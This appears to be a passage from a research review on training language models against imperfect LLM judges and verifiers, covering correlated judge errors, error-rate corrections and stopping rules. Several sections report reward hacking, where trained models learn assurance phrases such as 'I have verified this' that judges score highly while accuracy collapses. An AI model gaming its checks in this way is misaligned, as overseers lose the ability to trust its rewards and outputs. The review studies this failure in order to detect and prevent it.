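The same problem affects panels of prompted language models, even when they come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

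The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, but a developer would need correct answers to identify that judge. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent judges.

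All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the other items.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

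Ambiguous items, on which the human majority isn't clearly right, may explain some of this correlation, but they can't explain most of it. The effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

Judges of AI agents that operate computers show a similar pattern. *OSReward* (2026) found that a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three made mistakes on the same hard cases. At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict in 99% of cases, but in a large pool some judge will often be right by luck, and a developer doesn't know which one to believe.

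### Training on a panel's verdict

These studies measured judges on fixed outputs, but training can steer a model towards errors that the judges share. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths without an answer key. The reward was the log-probability that a language model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

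They then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model being trained and three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training because the model found stock phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

Anchoring the self-judging model with some correct answers worked much better. When it saw the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, its accuracy stayed stable. Even 1% largely prevented the collapse and protected the model better than three additional opinions on every problem. But 1% will not always be enough, since Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect checker on every second step to stop the "python" collapse.

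Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. To teach caution, they made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. One judge rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it rated the answer 96% likely to be correct.

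The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that each model could already answer. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of these 12 correct answers. After training on the vote, on questions outside the training set, the Qwen model refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, and the Llama model refused 95%. They refused only 14% and 4% of the capitals of present-day countries. For Qwen, the vote did more damage than any of the four judges Yue and Vance measured separately, which led it to refuse between 53% and 82% of former-state capitals.

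The training clearly did net harm in this category, and the damage can extend to the whole test. Using one of the judges alone, at the same strictness, lowered the Llama model's overall score from 80.7 to 69.0 out of 100, even though "I don't know" earned half credit.

Combining judges can still help when they make different mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, with two judges scoring each reply against a list of criteria. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training on one judge gave 0.296 and on the other about 0.339, while training on the average of their scores gave only 0.307. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of replies on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

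The gain over the better judge is small, but the gain over the plain mean suggests that the judges' individual mistakes had been harming the model. Discarding those replies cannot correct a preference that both judges share. Each judge, used alone, had trained the model to write much longer replies, raising the average from about 1,600 characters to 3,000 with one and 4,300 with the other. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tried the more ambitious remedy of estimating and correcting for the hidden causes of shared errors within reinforcement learning.

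## Judging in advance whether to train on a flawed signal

A developer deciding whether to train on a verifier or reward model usually knows how accurate it is on a fixed set of outputs. That accuracy doesn't measure whether the model being trained can learn to trigger the mistakes, or how the mistakes will change during training, and the outcome has often depended on both.

### How far accuracy predicts the outcome

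In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with reference answers and paired each with one right and one wrong reply. They tested how well language models could judge the replies when shown the reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, using several of these judges for the reward. Gupta and Joshi read the results as showing that training with the judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while training with those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

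| Judge | Accuracy | J | Accuracy without reference answers | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 55.4% | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 62.1% | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 74.4% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | n/a | Better |

Half the replies are right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right replies accepted and the share of wrong replies rejected. J is therefore twice the accuracy minus 1. All four values are positive, so every judge should have improved the model if the errors had been random. Qwen3-1.7B probably made different mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the benchmark, or mistakes that the model learned to exploit.

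The gap between 81% and 92% comes from four judges and one trained model, and no judge fell inside it, so it is not a general threshold. The benchmark's replies came from 22 other models and covered logic and general reasoning as well as maths. A different mix would give different accuracies. For example, the rule-based checker math-verify scored 85.6% on numerical answers and 51.6% on answers in words. On a harder version of the benchmark, where 70.9% of the replies are wrong, Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%, only slightly better than a judge that rejected every reply would have scored.

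Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake alike. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, show why this matters for best-of-n selection. Suppose a model is right with probability $q$ and the verifier accepts every right answer. As n grows, the chance that the selected answer is right approaches

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. With $q = 0.1$ and an FPR of 20%, the ceiling is 36%. A verifier that instead rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has the same J and the same accuracy on a balanced benchmark, yet selection with it approaches 100%. Both beat the starting 10%, so the ceiling by itself is a shortfall.

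Reward models that score each step of a solution err mostly by accepting wrong steps. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95.4% of right steps and 69.3% of wrong ones. In a standard training set for such models, 73.1% of the steps are right, so a model that rejects very little can still look fairly accurate there.

### Counting errors by their effect on the starting model

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred reply above the others. Shang and colleagues changed this test to reflect their finding that some errors do no harm. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

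$$\max_k U(y_k^-) < \max\{U(y^+),\, \bar U\}$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred reply, $y_k^-$ are the rejected ones and $\bar U$ is the average score of the starting model's own replies to the prompt. Suppose that average is 1.0, the preferred reply scores 0.2 and a rejected one scores 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. The harm-aware version doesn't, because both scores are below average and training will generally make both replies rarer. If the rejected reply scored 1.5, training would tend to promote it, and both versions would count the error. A further variant gives more weight to comparisons between replies that the starting model is likely to produce.

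To test these measures, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model's score as the true value. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but weighting by probability didn't consistently help. The rank correlations with the gains stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.56 could plausibly be due to chance, so none of these measures is a safe basis for choosing a reward model. Accuracy on a public benchmark predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

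The new measure also misses some errors when the starting model already has a bad habit that the reward model scores highly. The habit raises $\bar U$, so more ranking errors fall below it and are not counted. The experiment also compares reward models only with one another, whereas a developer who might decline to train needs to know whether training on the best of them would improve the starting model. The covariance of U and V over the model's own outputs is a more direct test of this, but it requires some trusted values of V.

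### Deciding where to ask people

Trusted judgments are expensive, so a developer may want to spend them where the signal is most likely to mislead. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose looking for replies on which the starting model and the reward model disagree. They sample several replies to a prompt and compute for each

$$\mathrm{PACS}(y) = \left|\frac{U(y)-\mu_U}{\sigma_U} - \frac{\log\pi_0(y)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

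where the means and standard deviations are those of the sampled replies. If a reply's score is 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1.5 below, the conflict is 3.5. A second measure, the Kendall-tau distance, compares the two rankings of all the replies and depends on how many pairs they put in opposite orders.

High conflict between the reward model and the starting model doesn't show which one is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' safety experiments, a reward model trained on violence correctly favored a safe reply that the starting model found improbable. It also rewarded advice on hiding toxic waste, because neither model had learned about environmental harm. Liu and colleagues therefore send all high-conflict replies to people, retrain the reward model on their answers, train the language model and repeat. They report that having people judge a small number of these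 replies improved results on two alignment tasks, even with a biased reward model.

The method treats agreement between the starting model and the reward model as fairly safe because the starting model is strong. This fails when both models share a fault. If the starting model already tends to flatter users and the reward model scores flattery highly, the flattering replies produce little conflict, so nobody checks them. The measure can also miss a rare exploit that is absent from the sampled replies. Length affects the measure too, since longer replies usually have lower total log-probability. That may be useful when the reward model favors length, but it could also give people many sound long replies to check.

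### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can adjust its rewards. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call one such adjustment a backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use it in the form

$$\hat U = \frac{U - \mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the same as with a perfect verifier.

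In ordinary GRPO this has no effect as long as J is positive, because the normalization undoes any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had.

Even in Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean removes the shift. With one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Multiplying the step size by $1/J$ and the KL penalty by $J$ would have the same effect. The correction can make up for speed lost to random error, but it doesn't change which answers training favors unless $J$ is negative, in which case it would reverse the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues assume that $J$ is positive.

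The table gives some of their results with Dr. GRPO, in percent. The last two rows use a real reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with an estimated false positive rate of 2.0% and an estimated false negative rate of 39.2%.

| Model and test | Errors | Uncorrected | Corrected | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Random, J = 0.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Random, J = 0.3 | 24.9 | 31.6 | 52.2 |
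| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Reward model | 52.5 | 59.2 | n/a |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Reward model | 70.9 | 73.2 | n/a |

The correction recovered only a quarter of what Qwen3-4B had lost. In the first row, it did better than correct rewards, although restoring the correct gradient should at most match them. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but larger steps could also explain the result.

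Some of the gains may be due to chance. Two runs with ordinary GRPO and real reward models applied the correction before the usual normalization, where by the paper's own argument it has no effect. Accuracy was still 3.7 points lower than without the correction in one run and 0.8 points higher in the other. Most of the gains with real reward models were between 2 and 5 points.

Their estimates of the error rates could also be too favorable, because they made the wrong maths answers for those estimates by changing numbers in correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

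Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). Giving accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FNR) has the required property. With the rates above, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. They average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely, and the false-positive rate affects only how strongly it does so. A small language model helps estimate the FNR during training by rechecking some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it when the false negatives depended on formatting. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

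Both corrections assume the error rates are the same for every question. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true noise rates. J is negative on the questions with such labels, even if the overall J is positive, so applying a single correction to all questions still trains the model in the wrong direction on these.

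*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar problem across languages. An exact-match checker that makes few mistakes overall can have very different false-negative rates in English, Japanese and Chinese, so no single correction fits all three. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### Doing nothing as a decision rule

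When the evidence about a signal is poor, a developer can keep the starting model, or train it but keep its behavior where the evidence is thin. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) developed the second option in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their agent learns from a fixed set of past experience. It keeps the old policy's probability for any action it has seen fewer than a chosen number of times in a given situation, and optimizes only the rest. This protects against errors from too little data, but not against a reward that is wrong in the same way every time, because each repetition would count as further evidence.

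Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study the choice to do nothing in economic policy. In the simplest version, a policy-maker wants to move an outcome by $y$. Each unit of action $a$ moves it by an unknown amount $\theta$, and the loss is $(y - \theta a)^2$. An estimate $X$ of $\theta$ has standard error $\sigma$. The common "plug-in" rule treats the estimate as exact and sets $a = y/X$. A cautious rule sets

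$$a = \frac{yX}{X^2+\sigma^2}$$

which is close to the plug-in rule when the estimate is precise and close to zero when it isn't. Suppose $y = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and the true effect is 0.5, but the estimate happens to be 0.1. The plug-in rule takes an action of 10, overshoots the target by 4 and incurs a loss of 16. Doing nothing costs 1, and the cautious rule costs 0.90.

They prove that when there is more than one target, doing nothing, whatever the data show, has the lowest worst-case expected loss, because the effects could be so badly aligned with the targets that any response to the data would only add noise. They still recommend the cautious rule because, with one instrument and at least two targets, its worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4% above the minimum, and it gains far more than doing nothing when the data are informative.

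In their model, the amount of noise in the estimate doesn't change the cautious rule's worst-case loss, but bias can raise it considerably. They therefore advise policy-makers to prefer a noisy, unbiased estimate to a precise one with moderate bias. A developer faces a similar choice between random and structured error when one verifier errs at random and a more accurate one has a consistent fault. For the developer, a smaller action would be a shorter run or a stronger KL penalty. The parallel is loose, because the model assumes linear effects, whereas a training run can change abruptly after the policy finds an exploit.

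Refusing every doubtful signal also has a drawback. Every practical signal contains errors, so a developer who planned only for the worst case would never train. Plesner's model gained 32 points with 40% of its groups flipped, and a strict rule against flawed signals would have prevented that gain. Training is also easier to undo than most economic policies. Suppose a run has a 60% chance of adding 10 points and a 40% chance of removing 20. Releasing the result without testing it loses 2 points on average. Testing it first and releasing it only if it beats the starting model gains 6 on average, before counting the cost of the run and the test. Developers therefore have much more reason to be cautious about releasing a model than about trying a short run, provided they have a test that doesn't share the signal's faults.

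### A worked decision

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A verifier can get worse as the model improves. They cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. At a 17% rejection rate, J is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of right answers.

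Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a language model's verdicts about maths solutions. Experts mark 400 of the model's answers before training and another 400 after a trial run of 100 steps. Each answer in a set is to a different question, because verifier errors on the same question tend to go together. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 160 of 400 (40%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
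| Right answers accepted | 144 of 160 (90%) | 198 of 210 (94%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48 of 240 (20%) | 150 of 190 (79%) |
| J | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Average reward | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Answers containing "I have verified this" | 20, of which 6 right | 200, of which 60 right |

Before training, J is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. That is good enough for a trial run but not for a long one, because the developer doesn't yet know whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's errors. An audit at this stage might show that the verifier accepts all 20 answers containing the phrase, including 14 wrong ones.

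After 100 steps, the false-positive rate has risen to 79%, whereas random errors would have left it near 20%. Someone who saw only that the model had improved by 12.5 points, give or take 7, and that J was still positive would continue training. The verifier accepts every answer that contains the phrase, though only 30% of those are right. Of the other 200 answers, 75% are right and the verifier accepts 74%.

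Splitting the covariance of score and true value, as for the "python" checker, gives +0.068 within the two groups and −0.029 between them. Accuracy will start to fall if the model learns to use the phrase more than 2.3 times as readily as it learns to solve the problems, and a phrase is easy to learn. If the phrase spreads to every answer and those answers stay right 30% of the time, accuracy will end up 10 points below where it started, while the average reward will be 1.

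Correcting for the error rates would not help, because dividing by a J of 0.15 would multiply every advantage by about 6.5, including those of wrong answers with the phrase. The developer should stop the run and keep the step-100 model, which is better than the starting one. Before training further, the developer should either remove such assurances from the solutions the verifier judges or mix in enough verdicts from a trusted checker, and then measure J again on 400 new answers from the step-100 model.
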